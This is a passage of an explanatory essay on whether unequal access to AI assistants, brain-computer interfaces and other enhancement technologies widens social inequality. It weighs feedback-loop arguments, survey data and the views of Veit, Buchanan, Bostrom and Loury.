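# Unequal access to AI-powered human enhancement: does it deepen social inequality, and what could be done?

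## What counts as AI-powered enhancement, and how people can be shut out of it

AI-powered human enhancement is the use of artificial intelligence, in software or in a device worn or implanted in the body, to let people do more than they normally could. Possible examples include a lawyer drafting a contract with a chatbot, a student wearing a headband that reads brain waves and a warehouse worker in a motorised suit. Much of this technology costs money, and some of it is scarce. In *Beyond Human*, the plan for a research workshop on the subject, Li, Withana and colleagues (2025) asked, if only people who can afford such enhancements get them, "does this innovation risk deepening inequality?" They left the question open, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as an enhancement.

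### Enhancement, tools and augmentation

In *AI as IA*, the philosophers Erler and Müller (2025) count a technology as human enhancement if it either improves some aspect of a person's functioning beyond what people consider normal or gives the person a capability that unenhanced humans lack. A pure therapy does neither, because it only restores or maintains health. Some treatments are both therapy and enhancement, and Erler and Müller call these therapeutic enhancements. COVID-19 vaccines, for example, protect health by conferring an immunity that humans do not normally have, and a paralysed person who moves a cursor by thought regains an ordinary ability by a means that unenhanced humans lack.

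Many things help people perform better without meeting either condition. A calculator gives its user the right answer by taking over the reasoning, and the user's own mathematical ability doesn't improve. On this view, the calculator is only a tool, as a chatbot that writes a manager's report would be. Erler and Müller suspected that most near-term AI aids to decision-making would fail to meet the conditions in the same way.

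One reply comes from the extended mind thesis, the claim that an outside object can become part of someone's mind. Andy Clark, one of its originators, set conditions for this: the person must have the resource reliably available, use it regularly, accept what it supplies more or less automatically, and be able to get the information easily. An assistant that its owner consults all day and always believes might qualify. The reply depends on the thesis, which many philosophers dispute, and it oddly implies that a user who checks the assistant's answers is less enhanced than one who accepts them without checking.

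So that their subject doesn't depend on this dispute, Erler and Müller propose a wider category, intellectual augmentation. It covers any technical improvement of decisions or mental performance, however it is achieved and whether or not the person's own functioning changes. It would include both a device that sharpened attention by stimulating the brain and one that beeped when the wearer's attention drifted.

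The wider category matters more for inequality because an employer who pays for finished work has little reason to care whether the ability is the worker's own or comes from an AI tool. The narrower distinction affects how long an advantage lasts, since only people whose own skill has grown keep that advantage when a subscription lapses.

RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, drew the lines differently in their November 2026 report, *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces*. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation* (2026), a summary and critique of the report, they place each use of a device on a continuum that runs from treatment through restoration, assistance and optimisation to augmentation. The position depends on the purpose, user and context, so the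 same headset can fall at different points for different people. A stroke patient may wear a headset to practise finger movements with a robotic hand, and an office worker may wear a similar one to concentrate. Erler and Müller would ask whether either wearer ends up above normal. A tired worker restored to ordinary alertness probably would not, but would still have an advantage over an equally tired colleague without a headset. Uses in the middle of the continuum can therefore matter to inequality, as augmentation can.

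### AI assistants and agents

Erler and Müller's examples of AI advisors were voice assistants such as Siri, software that helps doctors reach a diagnosis, and "robo-advisors" that manage savings, often for less than a human adviser charges. Each handles a narrow kind of decision. The assistants of late 2026 are far more general. A single frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) can draft, translate, analyse data and write software. It can also act as an agent, carrying out a long series of steps on a computer with little supervision.

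Generative AI is the only kind of enhancement technology that already offers a healthy adult a large advantage without surgery or special hardware. It mostly offers augmentation in Erler and Müller's sense, because the model does the work. Li and colleagues describe a study of designers in which some valued generative AI for its efficiency and others feared that it would make everyone's creative work alike.

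### Neural interfaces

A brain-computer interface (BCI) acquires brain signals, analyses them, translates them into commands and sends these to a device, according to EPTA's *Brain-Computer Interface Technology Assessment*. EPTA is a network of bodies that advise European parliaments on technology.

Devices can record brain activity from outside or inside the skull. In electroencephalography (EEG), electrodes on the scalp pick up the brain's electrical activity through bone and skin, which blur it. Implants get a clearer signal. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, divides them into electrodes that penetrate the cortex, electrodes that lie on its surface and devices that sit in the brain's veins. Implants are also less safe, and Erler and Müller list scarring, bleeding, infection and brain damage among their risks.

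The software then has to decode the signals by learning which patterns of brain activity go with which intention, usually from recordings made while the user attempts or imagines known movements. The Council of the EU (2024) called AI crucial for interpreting this data because the signals are so large and complex. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* describes Nancy Smith, who was paralysed from the neck down in a car crash. She imagined playing an on-screen keyboard, and her implant turned the brain activity into keystrokes, enough to play "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". People have used other systems to move wheelchairs, robotic limbs and exoskeletons, or to produce synthetic speech.

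Some BCIs stimulate the brain with electric current as well as reading its signals. Erler and Müller described these two-way devices as still in research and development. The German company CorTec has since used one in a patient recovering from a stroke. Alexander reported in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that the implant delivered stimulation to support his motor recovery and also let him control a computer by thought. CorTec's chief executive believes no single implant had done both before.

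Almost all the solid results concern patients. *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) had helped people with severe disabilities to communicate and use robotic limbs in clinical trials, but that none of these devices was yet on the market. China's medical regulator then approved Neuracle Technology's NEO implant on 13 March 2026, and on 13 July surgeons in Shanghai gave it to its first commercial patient, a man whose hands had been impaired in a car accident ten years earlier. The system reads signals from just outside the brain's outer membrane and restores hand movement through external assistive devices, according to *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026), an article on the news site China Economic Net.

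In the United States, Elon Musk's company Neuralink received permission in November 2026 to begin LINK, a pivotal trial, the late-stage kind that can support an application to sell a device. The company's robot threads flexible electrodes into the brain, and software turns the activity behind intended movements into computer commands. More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's earlier work. The implant remains investigational, and Silverman noted in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that it restores neither movement nor natural speech. The safety record for implants of every type is a poor basis for operating on healthy people because, as Tu cautions, it rests on small groups of patients, some of whom appear in more than one study, and on incomplete long-term follow-up.

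Healthy people can buy headbands and headsets with modest abilities. Affordable ones can detect whether a wearer is broadly alert, awake or focused, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Navigating the neurotechnology frontier*. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *8 recommendations to shape the future of our brain commons* (2026) warns of a significant gap between marketing claims and what consumer products can do. Erler and Müller discuss an EEG headband from BrainCo that some Chinese schools tried out on pupils. Researchers have questioned how accurately such headsets measure brain activity. Even a correct reading of attention may not show whether the wearer is attending to the lesson or to a phone, and pupils might concentrate harder simply because they know someone is watching.

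RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations found that no brain-computer interface (BCI) on the market has demonstrated robust augmentation beyond normal human capability under real-world conditions. Some devices may still offer small benefits that nobody has measured properly. But the finding means that rich people cannot currently buy a better mind through a brain implant or headband, and that claims about a neurally enhanced elite are about the future.

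Estimates of how near that future is rest on expert opinion. RAND Europe and its partner interviewed nine researchers and company staff and held a workshop in Brussels. These experts expected the first real enhancement to be control of external devices, followed by decoding speech without surgery. New senses would take longer and need implants, and better thinking or emotional control would need a deeper understanding of the brain. The report gives no dates. The researcher Damien Coyle, in Atlantico's *Connexion cerveau-machine* (2026), thought that wearable BCIs might become common in five to ten years. Tech.eu's *Cerebionics wants to turn human intent into commands for machines* (2026) describes a product in development that fits the order the RAND experts expected, a portable BCI for people whose hands, eyes or voice are already busy.

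### Extended reality, exoskeletons and extra limbs

Extended reality (XR) means virtual, augmented and mixed reality, delivered through headsets or glasses. Glasses can show directions or a translation while leaving the hands free, and much of their usefulness comes from the AI assistant inside them. Powered exoskeletons add force to the wearer's own movements. Li and colleagues describe several experiments with extra robotic limbs. In one, people learned to control a robotic tentacle much as they would a natural limb. Another used virtual reality to study how people manage additional arms with different degrees of intelligence. Disabled workers have also operated several robotic avatars in parallel to do jobs in a café without being there.

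The more decisions such a device makes, the less clear it is whether the user's ability has grown or only the device's. Li and colleagues ask whether an exoskeleton that moves before its wearer intends to move is assisting the wearer or taking control.

Most of these systems are still laboratory research. In late 2026, a healthy person can buy headsets, smart glasses and some powered exoskeletons, but nothing on sale lets them "move a third arm", as Nexithon Technologies put it. The exoskeletons with the clearest purpose are medical, such as a brain-controlled one for the legs that a team at Tianjin University built for rehabilitation. For now, then, unequal access to enhancement among healthy people mostly means unequal access to AI models and, to a lesser extent, to wearables.

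### Four ways of being shut out

Price is the most familiar barrier. The U.S. Government Accountability Office put wearable brain-computer interfaces at hundreds to thousands of dollars and warned that this might make access unequal. Erler and Müller note that many people would get such devices through a school or an employer, so a person can also miss out because of where they study or work.

Selective release shuts out people who could easily pay. AI developers sometimes give chosen customers a new model before the public, and keep other models for their own staff. Implant developers have to be selective because trials are open only to people who fit the protocol. Neuralink has said that people with ALS, a degenerative nerve disease, may be eligible for LINK, subject to screening. A healthy person is not eligible, however rich. Developers in both fields often restrict access partly for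 safety, which makes this barrier harder to condemn than a high price, though well-connected firms may still profit from it.

A third barrier is lack of skill. Someone may have a powerful assistant but not know what to ask it or when to distrust it. Erler and Müller speak of digital literacy and, for neural devices, "BCI literacy", and GAO notes that some BCIs require training that may burden their users. Courses and practice can narrow these differences in skill.

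People can also be shut out because a device does not fit their body or brain. Erler and Müller observe that people differ in the brain activity a brain-computer interface (BCI) has to capture, and that extra teaching may not be enough for those who struggle to use one for this reason. Software that gives health advice may also be less reliable for ethnic minorities if its training data included too few of them. Li and colleagues trace many impractical assistive tools to designers who left out the eventual users, which is the argument for co-design, or designing a device with those users from the start.

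### Gaps and positional goods

Price and selective release mostly produce an access gap, where some groups can't get a technology or can get only a worse version. For example, one person may have a weak free model while another has unlimited use of a frontier model. Poor skills and poorly suited tools produce a benefit gap, where some groups gain less than others from the same technology. Closing the access gap may not close the benefit gap, and can widen it if people who were already ahead make better use of the technology.

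Whether a gap has grown also depends on how it is measured. The relative gap is the ratio between two people's positions, and the absolute gap is the difference between them. Suppose one worker earns 100 a day and another earns 400, and an AI assistant raises their earnings to 200 and 600. The ratio falls from four to three, but the difference rises from 300 to 400, so people can correctly conclude from the same figures either that the assistant reduced inequality or that it increased it.

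A positional good is one whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have. Extra speed in a competitive examination is worth most when the other candidates lack it, and if everyone gains the same amount, the ranking stays the same. Pain relief, by contrast, is just as valuable when everyone has it. Many enhancements would be positional in one use and not in another. An AI tutor that helps a student outrank classmates may also help the student understand chemistry, which is useful even if the whole class has the same tutor.

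## The case that paid enhancement will widen inequality

People who expect paid enhancement to widen inequality usually argue that the gap in access grows over time. Someone who can afford an enhancement early earns more because of it, spends part of the extra money on the next one, and so stays ahead. The philosopher Emma Gordon and the neuroscientist Anil Seth describe this loop for brain implants in healthy people in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (2024). In their scenario, the implants go on sale at a high price and stay expensive, so rich buyers add a cognitive advantage to their financial one. If each advantage then increased the other, society could end up with a "cognitive divide" between enhanced and unenhanced people.

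The loop would work for an AI subscription or a pair of smart glasses as well as for an implant, provided that the product is expensive and raises its owner's income.

### From an early purchase to a lasting lead

The argument begins with price. In *Do We Need Responsible XR?*, McGill, O'Hagan and colleagues (2025) gave 2025 figures of $10,000 (projected) for Orion, Meta's augmented-reality glasses, and $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro. The subscription costs $2,400 a year, which is 12% of a $20,000 income but just over 1% of a $200,000 income. A rich household can therefore try a new tool before anyone knows whether it is worth the money, while a poor one has good reason to wait.

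McGill and colleagues use a job interview to show how better tools could lead to higher income. A candidate competes against people who have better AI, "more seamless perceptual augmentation" (devices that add to what they see and hear), and more practice using both. The candidate could lose the job despite being equally able. The practice may matter more than the hardware, because someone who buys the same glasses two years later will still have less experience using them.

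Enhancement may not lead to higher earnings. Shook, Galvagni and Giordano (2014), in *Cognitive enhancement kept within contexts*, warn that a better score on a laboratory test doesn't show that someone has become better at anything outside the laboratory. They compare cognitive enhancers with anabolic steroids, which add muscle but don't make anyone good at a sport without training in it. A device that sharpened concentration might raise pay only for people whose work rewarded concentration and who had time to train with the device. That could make inequality worse if people in well-paid jobs are more likely to have such work and the time to train. Pay might also not rise if employers kept the whole gain or passed it on to customers in lower prices.

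Paid enhancement could keep widening inequality if the extra earnings it brought paid for the next upgrade. In *Transcending the brain* (2019), the medical researchers Khan and Aziz expected that private sale of brain enhancement would leave poorer people unable to afford it and create "a monetary divide within the society". They also pointed out that society already tolerates unequal access to plastic surgery. But a facelift, though it may help someone's career, doesn't usually pay for the next one, whereas an enhancement that raised productivity year after year could pay for its own replacement.

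Parents could pass on their lead by buying enhancements for their children as well as leaving them money. In *서울대 졸업장보다 뇌 속 ‘칩’ 등급 본다?* (2026), a column in the South Korean daily Hankyoreh (한겨레), the futures researcher Son Hyeon-ju imagines a job interview in Seoul in 2050. The applicant has a mathematics degree from Seoul National University, but the interviewers ask about the model and ratings of his brain chip. In what Son calls a neuro-meritocracy, people buy ability, and society blames those who fall behind for failing to upgrade, where it once blamed them for not working hard. Son argues that a hierarchy based on universities leaves families some room to rise from one generation to the next. But if only the wealthy could afford the chips, their children would start with a cognitive lead and could pass it on to their own children.

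Some scientists who work on brain implants share this worry. *Researchers' Ethical Concerns About Using Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Enhancement* covers people working on implants that adjust their electrical stimulation to the brain's activity. Among them, 35% raised concerns about socioeconomic consequences, and one feared that "People of means could augment their abilities and their children's abilities."

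The lead could also carry over into politics. In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, the philosopher Bognar (2025) notes that inequalities of power and wealth "can easily translate into entrenched political dominance". He also sees a weakness in arguments that start from unequal access, because anyone who assumes that only an elite can get a beneficial technology has to explain why governments have neither banned it nor made it more widely available. One possible explanation is that an enhanced minority with more money could lobby against the taxes and subsidies that would let others catch up. McGill and colleagues expect a few nations to benefit ahead of emerging ones. Inequality between countries would be even harder to limit, because rich countries can choose to share their gains through foreign aid but no world government can compel them to.

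### How much a four-year delay matters

Suppose that a richer family earns 200 a year and a poorer family earns 100, and that neither income would otherwise change. A new tool raises its owner's income by 5% a year. The richer family buys it at once, and the poorer family buys it four years later, when the price has fallen. After ten years, the richer family has had ten years of growth and earns about 326 (200 × 1.05¹⁰), while the poorer family has had six and earns about 134 (100 × 1.05⁶). The ratio between their incomes has risen from 2 to 2.43 and stays there, because both incomes now grow at the same rate. The absolute gap has grown from 100 to 192 and continues to grow by 5% a year.

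Now suppose that the tool gives a one-off rise of 20%. For four years the richer family earns 240 and the poorer family 100, a ratio of 2.4. Then the poorer family buys the tool, its income rises to 120, and the ratio returns to 2. The absolute gap is then 120, up from 100 before either family had the tool.

The delay is four years in both cases. The outcomes differ because in one, the tool is assumed to raise the growth of income and not just its level. The lasting rise in the ratio, a factor of 1.05⁴ or about 1.22, equals the four years of growth that the poorer family missed.

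A chatbot that halves the time it takes to write a letter gives a one-off gain. A tool that helped its owner learn faster every year, or win promotions that led to further promotions, would let the owner's advantage keep growing. AI subscriptions fall somewhere between the two. Frontier models keep improving, so a subscriber may get a new gain every few months, and for a while this looks like a growing advantage. But someone who subscribes four years late immediately gets the same model as early subscribers, though not the practice and savings they have built up.

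The feedback comes from those savings. In the one-off case, the richer family earns an extra 160 over four years before the poorer family gains anything. Suppose it spends some of this on a new upgrade that raises its income by another 20%, that further upgrades appear every four years, and that the poorer family is always one behind. The income ratio then stays at 2.4 indefinitely, which is higher than at the start but doesn't keep rising.

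Gordon and Seth fear something worse, that the early group "bootstraps itself away from other groups" even while parts of the technology become more widely available. For that to happen, the poorer family's delay has to lengthen. If the family fell two upgrades behind, the ratio would be 2.88, and if it never bought an upgrade, the ratio would rise without limit. The delay could lengthen if each upgrade cost more than the last, or if employers started to require the latest version for the jobs that would have paid for it. It would shorten if prices fell quickly, as they did for mobile phones. Gordon and Seth acknowledge the phone example but reply that not everyone has a laptop.

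### Enhancements that go out of date

In *Yesterday's Child* (2019), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that gene editing would also create inequality between people enhanced at different dates. Meaningful genetic enhancement would probably require editing an embryo, so each person would have only one chance at it. If the technology improved quickly, children conceived in 2035 would have better enhancements than those conceived in 2030, and those conceived in 2040 better ones still. Employers would want each new cohort for a few years and then prefer the next. People with older edits would have fewer job opportunities and lower wages, and the date of a person's enhancement would become a new basis of social rank.

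*Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, a reply to Sparrow in Bioethics Today, points out that his argument differs from the usual complaint about wealth. The inequality comes from edits going out of date, so it would arise even if every embryo received the best edit of its year for free. The reply also objects that the argument rests on speculation about rapid progress, which other authors dispute. Sparrow is himself unsure that progress will be rapid, but he argues that people who think genetic enhancement is worth debating now must be assuming it will be, and so should accept what follows from that assumption.

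Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, observed that the owner of an exoskeleton can buy a better one, and that someone who takes a drug to need less sleep can often switch to a newer drug. Brain implants are harder to replace because surgery may remove tissue or leave scars that rule out a later device. Some implants might also work well only if surgeons put them in while the brain is still highly adaptable. Audiologists already recommend cochlear implants as early as possible for children who are deaf before they learn to speak. Gordon and Seth add that implanted electrodes tend to detach or shift and may damage the tissue around them.

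Sparrow's argument therefore carries over to implants to the extent that people can't replace them. But being unable to replace them could narrow the gap between rich and poor. Suppose that an implant raises income by 20%, that a model sold four years later raises it by 40%, and that nobody with the old model can switch. If a family earning 200 buys the first model and a family earning 100 buys the second, their incomes rise to 240 and 140, and the ratio between them falls from 2 to about 1.7. The feedback argument works only if early buyers can upgrade, and Sparrow's works only if they can't, so both can't apply in full to the same person's implant. They can both apply across generations, though, if rich parents buy the newest model for each child and poor parents can't.

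An AI subscription hardly goes out of date, because the provider can replace the model for all its subscribers at once, but subscribers have to keep paying. Sparrow noticed that in consumer electronics the price of a given feature usually falls while the price of the most advanced product stays roughly constant. If AI follows the same pattern, a poorer household might afford the best model for a few months and then switch to a cheaper one, while a richer household keeps the best model throughout.

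Losing an enhancement can also leave a person worse off than never having had it. Sparrow describes someone who never learned to read because an implant gave them direct access to the internet, and whose implant stopped working after its manufacturer went out of business. A pupil who relied on a chatbot for all written work would have a milder version of this problem if their family stopped paying for the chatbot. Patients with medical implants already face a similar risk because, as Gordon and Seth note, they depend on the company behind the implant to maintain it.

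### What the public expects

Most Americans think that widespread use of brain implants would increase inequality. *AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 10,260 US adults in November 2021. Pew recruits its online panel by random sampling of home addresses and weights the answers to match the adult population. It asked about computer chips surgically implanted in the brain to let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Of those surveyed, 57% thought widespread use of the chips would increase the gap between higher- and lower-income Americans, 10% thought it would decrease the gap and 30% thought the gap would not change much. When Pew asked the same about driverless cars, 46% expected a wider gap, 8% a narrower one and 46% little change. So part of the pessimism about chips may reflect a general view of expensive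 new technology.

Of the respondents, 62% also said that the chips would definitely or probably make people more productive at their jobs, which is close to accepting the link between enhancement and earnings. Only 20% wanted a chip themselves, but 60% thought that most people would feel pressure to get one if they became widespread. People with more education were generally more favourable across a range of possible enhancements, which suggests that willingness to adopt could add to the advantage of being able to pay.

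About 70% of respondents thought widespread use of the chips would go too far in eliminating natural differences between people, and 57% expected a wider income gap, so at least a quarter must have held both views. The two are compatible if differences that people buy replace the ones they are born with, which is roughly what Son means by neuro-meritocracy.

These answers are guesses about a product that nobody sells. Only 5% of respondents had heard a lot about the idea, and 32% had heard a little. The survey also took place a year before ChatGPT's release, so it is a poor guide to what people now expect from AI assistants.

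Pew also asked about brain chips in 2016, when 73% said that inequality would increase because only the wealthy would be able to get the chips at first, according to the trade publication McKnight's Senior Living. The fall to 57% in 2021 probably doesn't mean that Americans had become less worried. The 2016 statement, as reported, already contained a reason to agree with it, while the 2021 question was about a time when the chips were in widespread use. Even with widespread use, a majority expected a wider gap.

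### The fear of two kinds of people

Some people fear more than a wider income gap. Discover's *Americans fear enhanced humans will worsen inequality* reported that many participants in Pew's focus groups feared eugenics and "superhumans" who might impose their will on others.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama expressed this fear by asking, in a passage that Bognar quotes, what would happen to political rights if we could breed "some people with saddles on their backs, and others with boots and spurs". By Bognar's account, Fukuyama reasons that human rights depend on human nature and human nature depends on our genes, so changing our genes endangers our rights. This reasoning may or may not hold for gene editing, but it doesn't apply to an AI subscription or a headset, because neither changes the user's genes.

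The legal scholar Maxwell Mehlman has argued that a free market in genetic enhancement would make existing inequality worse. In *Genetic Enhancement*, he also suggested making enhanced people fiduciaries for the unenhanced in some competitive situations, which would oblige them to act in the unenhanced person's interest, as a trustee must. The law usually imposes such a duty where one party depends heavily on another's knowledge or power. That dependence gives the other party a much larger advantage than a somewhat faster worker has over a colleague.

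The feedback argument does not require such large effects. In the example, a gain of 5% a year was enough to move the ratio from 2 to 2.43, which would not make the two families different kinds of people. A real division would require the abilities of the two groups to stop overlapping. If an ability follows a bell curve and an enhancement raises the average by 3 points on an IQ scale, about 42% of unenhanced people would still score higher than the average enhanced person. A rise of 15 points would reduce that share to 16%, and it would take a rise of about 45 points to reduce it to roughly one in 740.

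Current implants fall far short of this. According to Gordon and Seth, the best have around 1,000 electrodes, each of which typically detects only a few of the cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons. They expect near-term enhancement to be something like operating phone apps by thought.

Bognar finds the extreme version of the two-class society hard to take seriously. He argues that nobody has plausibly explained how it would come about, and that a tyrant who wanted soldiers or workers would find it cheaper and safer to build machines than to breed people. He also considers the objection that people would choose different combinations of enhancements, producing a continuous range instead of two distinct groups. He accepts this but replies that the range would still widen as new enhancements arrived. He does think a milder two-class society could arise, even if everyone could afford safe enhancements.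 In his scenario, a large part of the population refuses them out of distrust, as many people refused COVID-19 vaccines, and their descendants gradually become an underclass.

A small group could also come to dominate while most people's abilities still overlapped, because modest differences in the average have large effects at the top of the range. About 2.3% of unenhanced people score above 130 on an IQ scale. If an enhancement raised the average by 15 points, about 16% of enhanced people would score above 130, seven times the share. If employers and voters filled leading positions from people scoring above 130, and half the population were enhanced, the enhanced would hold nearly nine in ten of those positions. The domination that Fukuyama feared could therefore happen without dividing people into two kinds, although it would take an enhancement far stronger than any now on sale.

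## The case that enhancement will spread and help the worse-off

Defenders of enhancement usually accept that rich people will get it first, but they expect early buyers to pay for its development, after which the price will fall and others will buy it too. They also argue that many enhancements help the least able people most, and that a more able population would invent and produce more for everybody. They point out that societies don't ban good schools and hospitals just because others are worse.

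### The inequality objection

The philosopher Walter Veit (2018) opposes what he calls the inequality objection, which he sets out as a formal argument in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Threat of Inequality*. Its premises are that human enhancement widens existing inequalities, that inequality harms society, and that policy makers should prohibit new technologies that harm society. It follows that they should prohibit human enhancement. Veit discusses only cognitive enhancement, because he thinks it gives a more serious competitive advantage than other kinds and that if it is acceptable, the others should be too. He republished the paper in November 2026 with a short new introduction (Veit, 2026).

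Veit argues against every premise, although he only needs to refute one to block the conclusion. Many people who worry about unequal access wouldn't accept the third premise. They could want subsidies instead of a ban, and Veit looks favourably on public funding too. So even if he refutes the objection as he states it, enhancement might still widen inequality.

Veit's definition of enhancement helps his case. He follows the philosopher Julian Savulescu and counts any change in a person's biology or psychology that improves their chances of leading a good life. Almost all medical treatment then counts as enhancement, and hardly anyone would stop a new treatment because rich patients will get it first. The definition also excludes anything that makes its user's life worse, such as a memory drug that left people unable to forget trivial details. It doesn't exclude enhancements that harm people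 who lack them, which is what the objection is about. An AI assistant that leaves its user's mind unchanged falls outside the definition, but most of Veit's reasoning about prices and productivity still applies to it.

### Loans, patents and falling prices

Veit says that nobody has produced evidence for the first premise. In 2018 few people used any cognitive enhancement stronger than a drug, so evidence would have been scarce whether or not the premise was true. He also answers the bioethicist Erik Parens's version of the feedback argument, which he thinks works only if enhancements are good investments. A sports car would deliver pizzas faster, but a pizzeria would do better to spend the money on more staff. If an enhancement did pay for itself, poorer people could borrow to buy it, as students borrow for university, and employers might supply it free, as many now supply coffee.

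Loans would help low earners less than this suggests, because everyone faces the same price but the gain usually rises with pay. Suppose an enhancement costs 10,000 a year and raises earnings by 20%. Someone earning 200,000 would gain 40,000 a year, or 30,000 after paying for it. Someone earning 20,000 would gain only 4,000 and end up 6,000 worse off, so no sensible bank would lend them the money. An employer choosing whose enhancement to pay for would favour the higher earner for the same reason. Veit's argument holds for the lower earner only if the price falls below 4,000.

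How quickly the price falls depends on the kind of enhancement. In Boing Boing's *The ethics of upgrading your brain with implants* (2017), the researcher Anders Sandberg said he was "not too worried" about access, because devices and pills typically get exponentially cheaper. He expected enhancements that needed weeks of training or visits to a specialist to stay expensive, because the price of services depends on salaries. A brain implant requires both a device and surgery, so the chip might get cheaper as other electronics do, but the surgeon's fee wouldn't.

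The philosopher Allen Buchanan drew a similar line in an interview with Andersen (2012), *Get Ready For Cognitive Enhancement*. He presumed that brain surgery, advanced brain-computer interfaces and the genetic engineering of embryos would be very expensive, and thought they could cause serious inequality. He was more hopeful about drugs. A patent lets its owner charge a high price and recover the cost of research, but when it expires, rival manufacturers push the price down. In the rest of the interview, reprinted in Hidden Truth News' *Humans will be Enhanced 'Again'* (2012), Buchanan observed that Walmart sold more than 130 off-patent drugs at four dollars for a month's supply.

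In *The Case for Enhancing People* (The New Atlantis, 2011), the science writer Ronald Bailey went further and called worries about an "enhancement divide" largely illusory. He expected near-term enhancements to be pills and injections that almost anyone who wanted them could get, and he expected the price of HIV drugs to fall from about $15,000 a year to below $300 once their patents expired. But an AI subscription has no patent to expire, and the nearest equivalent to an off-patent drug is an older model that the provider or a competitor sells for less.

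### Literacy and phones

Buchanan also argues from history. Literacy, numeracy, science and computers all enhanced people's minds, and he has said that some of these advances spread quickly after an initial period in which only elites had them. Mobile phones reached hundreds of millions of people faster than anyone had imagined. He thought that drugs, or a safe way of stimulating the brain with weak currents through the scalp, might spread much faster than literacy did. He also accepted that some technologies spread slowly, which can lead to inequality.

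On his account, people who already have an enhancement often gain when others get it, which economists call a network effect. The only literate person in the world would have some advantages but very little to read. Positional goods work the opposite way, losing value to their owners as others get them, though one skill can have both features. Literacy lets people write to each other, and it also gives an applicant for a clerk's job an advantage over those who can't read.

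Literacy is a better precedent for state action than for the market. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) note in *Cognitive Enhancement* that governments made basic education mandatory and that society still penalises people who can't read. Buchanan expected governments to subsidise an enhancement that clearly raised national productivity, as they subsidise education. In a passage that Bailey quotes, Buchanan suggests that a state that failed to ensure access to such an enhancement might seem as culpable as one that left its citizens illiterate or without immunisation. Bailey worried that a state with such a strong interest in productivity might impose enhancement on people who didn't want it.

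### Whether the weakest gain most

An enhancement that reached everyone would leave the relative income gap unchanged if it raised all incomes by the same percentage, but it could narrow the gap if it helped the weakest performers most. In *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, Bostrom and Roache (2007) expect biomedical enhancements to help the weakest most, because correcting a specific deficit is usually easier than improving a brain that already works efficiently. Veit adds the case of modafinil, a narcolepsy drug that some healthy people take to stay alert. He cites a study of student volunteers to support the view that it helps people of higher ability less and may even impair those far above average. Bostrom and Sandberg called such support "tentative".

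Even if less able people do gain more from enhancement, that narrows the gap between more and less able people, which Bostrom and Sandberg point out is separate from the gap between rich and poor. Suppose that two pupils score 50 and two score 80, and that one of each pair comes from a rich family. A drug adds 15 points to a low score and 5 to a high one, but only the rich families can afford it. The rich pupils now score 65 and 85, while the poor pupils still score 50 and 80. The rich pupils' scores are closer together, but their average, which used to equal the poor pupils' average, is now 10 points higher. Veit's claim about modafinil depends on everyone having access to it.

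His similar claim about genes depends on the same condition. Scientists knew more about the genes behind inherited diseases than about those behind talent, so he expected genetic enhancement to help people with the worst luck in what he calls the natural lottery.

Bostrom and Roache's reason is biological and doesn't carry over to an AI assistant. A brain that works well may have little room for improvement, but software outside the brain can keep adding to what an able person produces.

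### Loury on AI and the rewards of ability

In an UnHerd essay, the economist Glenn Loury (2026) asks how AI will affect the link between cognitive ability and pay. He considers the link strong, citing the political scientist Charles Murray on the correlation between ability and lifetime earnings. AI could strengthen it by complementing human intelligence, which would make capable people more productive and widen their lead, or weaken it by substituting for human intelligence, since high ability is worth less when AI can do work that used to require it.

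Loury models the first case on the economist Sherwin Rosen's work on superstars. Record deals, radio and the best concert venues let a slightly better singer reach millions more people than her nearest rival, so a small difference in talent became a huge difference in pay. A top lawyer could likewise use AI to search more case law and draft faster, while still relying on her own judgment about what matters. Small differences in ability would then produce large differences in income, and much of the profit from frontier AI might go to a few firms and their owners.

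For the second case, he compares AI with eyeglasses. Glasses stopped poor eyesight from being a lifelong handicap at work, even though they didn't give everyone perfect vision. AI might do the same for average reasoning. A nurse practitioner with diagnostic software could approach some of a specialist's judgment, and a small-business owner could do work that used to take several professionals. Discipline, judgment and social intelligence would then count for more, and quick thinking for less.

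Loury doesn't think the technology itself settles which case will come true. In the near to medium term, he expects AI mainly to complement high-level thinking, "intensifying inequality before any equalizing diffusion takes hold". Workers and firms would later adapt, but unevenly. He expects people without stable homes, good schools and strong social networks to fall behind, because such surroundings teach the judgment needed to use AI well. In his example, a junior analyst's AI system produces a polished financial report in seconds. An inexperienced analyst may accept the report, while a seasoned one checks its assumptions and sometimes rejects it. Both have the same tool, so cheaper access wouldn't help the inexperienced analyst much.

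Little measurement supports this forecast. Loury mentions the premiums that companies such as Google and OpenAI pay for talent, and the pressure on entry- and mid-level jobs in journalism and graphic design. Trials that give strong and weak workers the same tool test the idea more directly.

The eyeglasses comparison is also incomplete, because glasses help a short-sighted tailor only while customers still need a tailor. If AI supplies a skill that a weaker worker lacks, the worker may do better work and earn more, or the employer may decide that the software can do the job alone. AI substitutes for human intelligence in both cases, but the worker gains only in the first. Loury allows for the second when he writes that AI may replace people's abilities where they lack the training to direct it.

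### Gains for people without the enhancement

Veit's second premise is that inequality harms society. He doesn't deny that it can, but he argues that the benefits of enhancement may be larger. One enhanced scientist might discover a cure, and a 10% rise in workforce productivity could do a lot of good in the long run. Few patients would object to a surgeon taking a drug to concentrate during a difficult operation just because it gave the surgeon an edge over colleagues.

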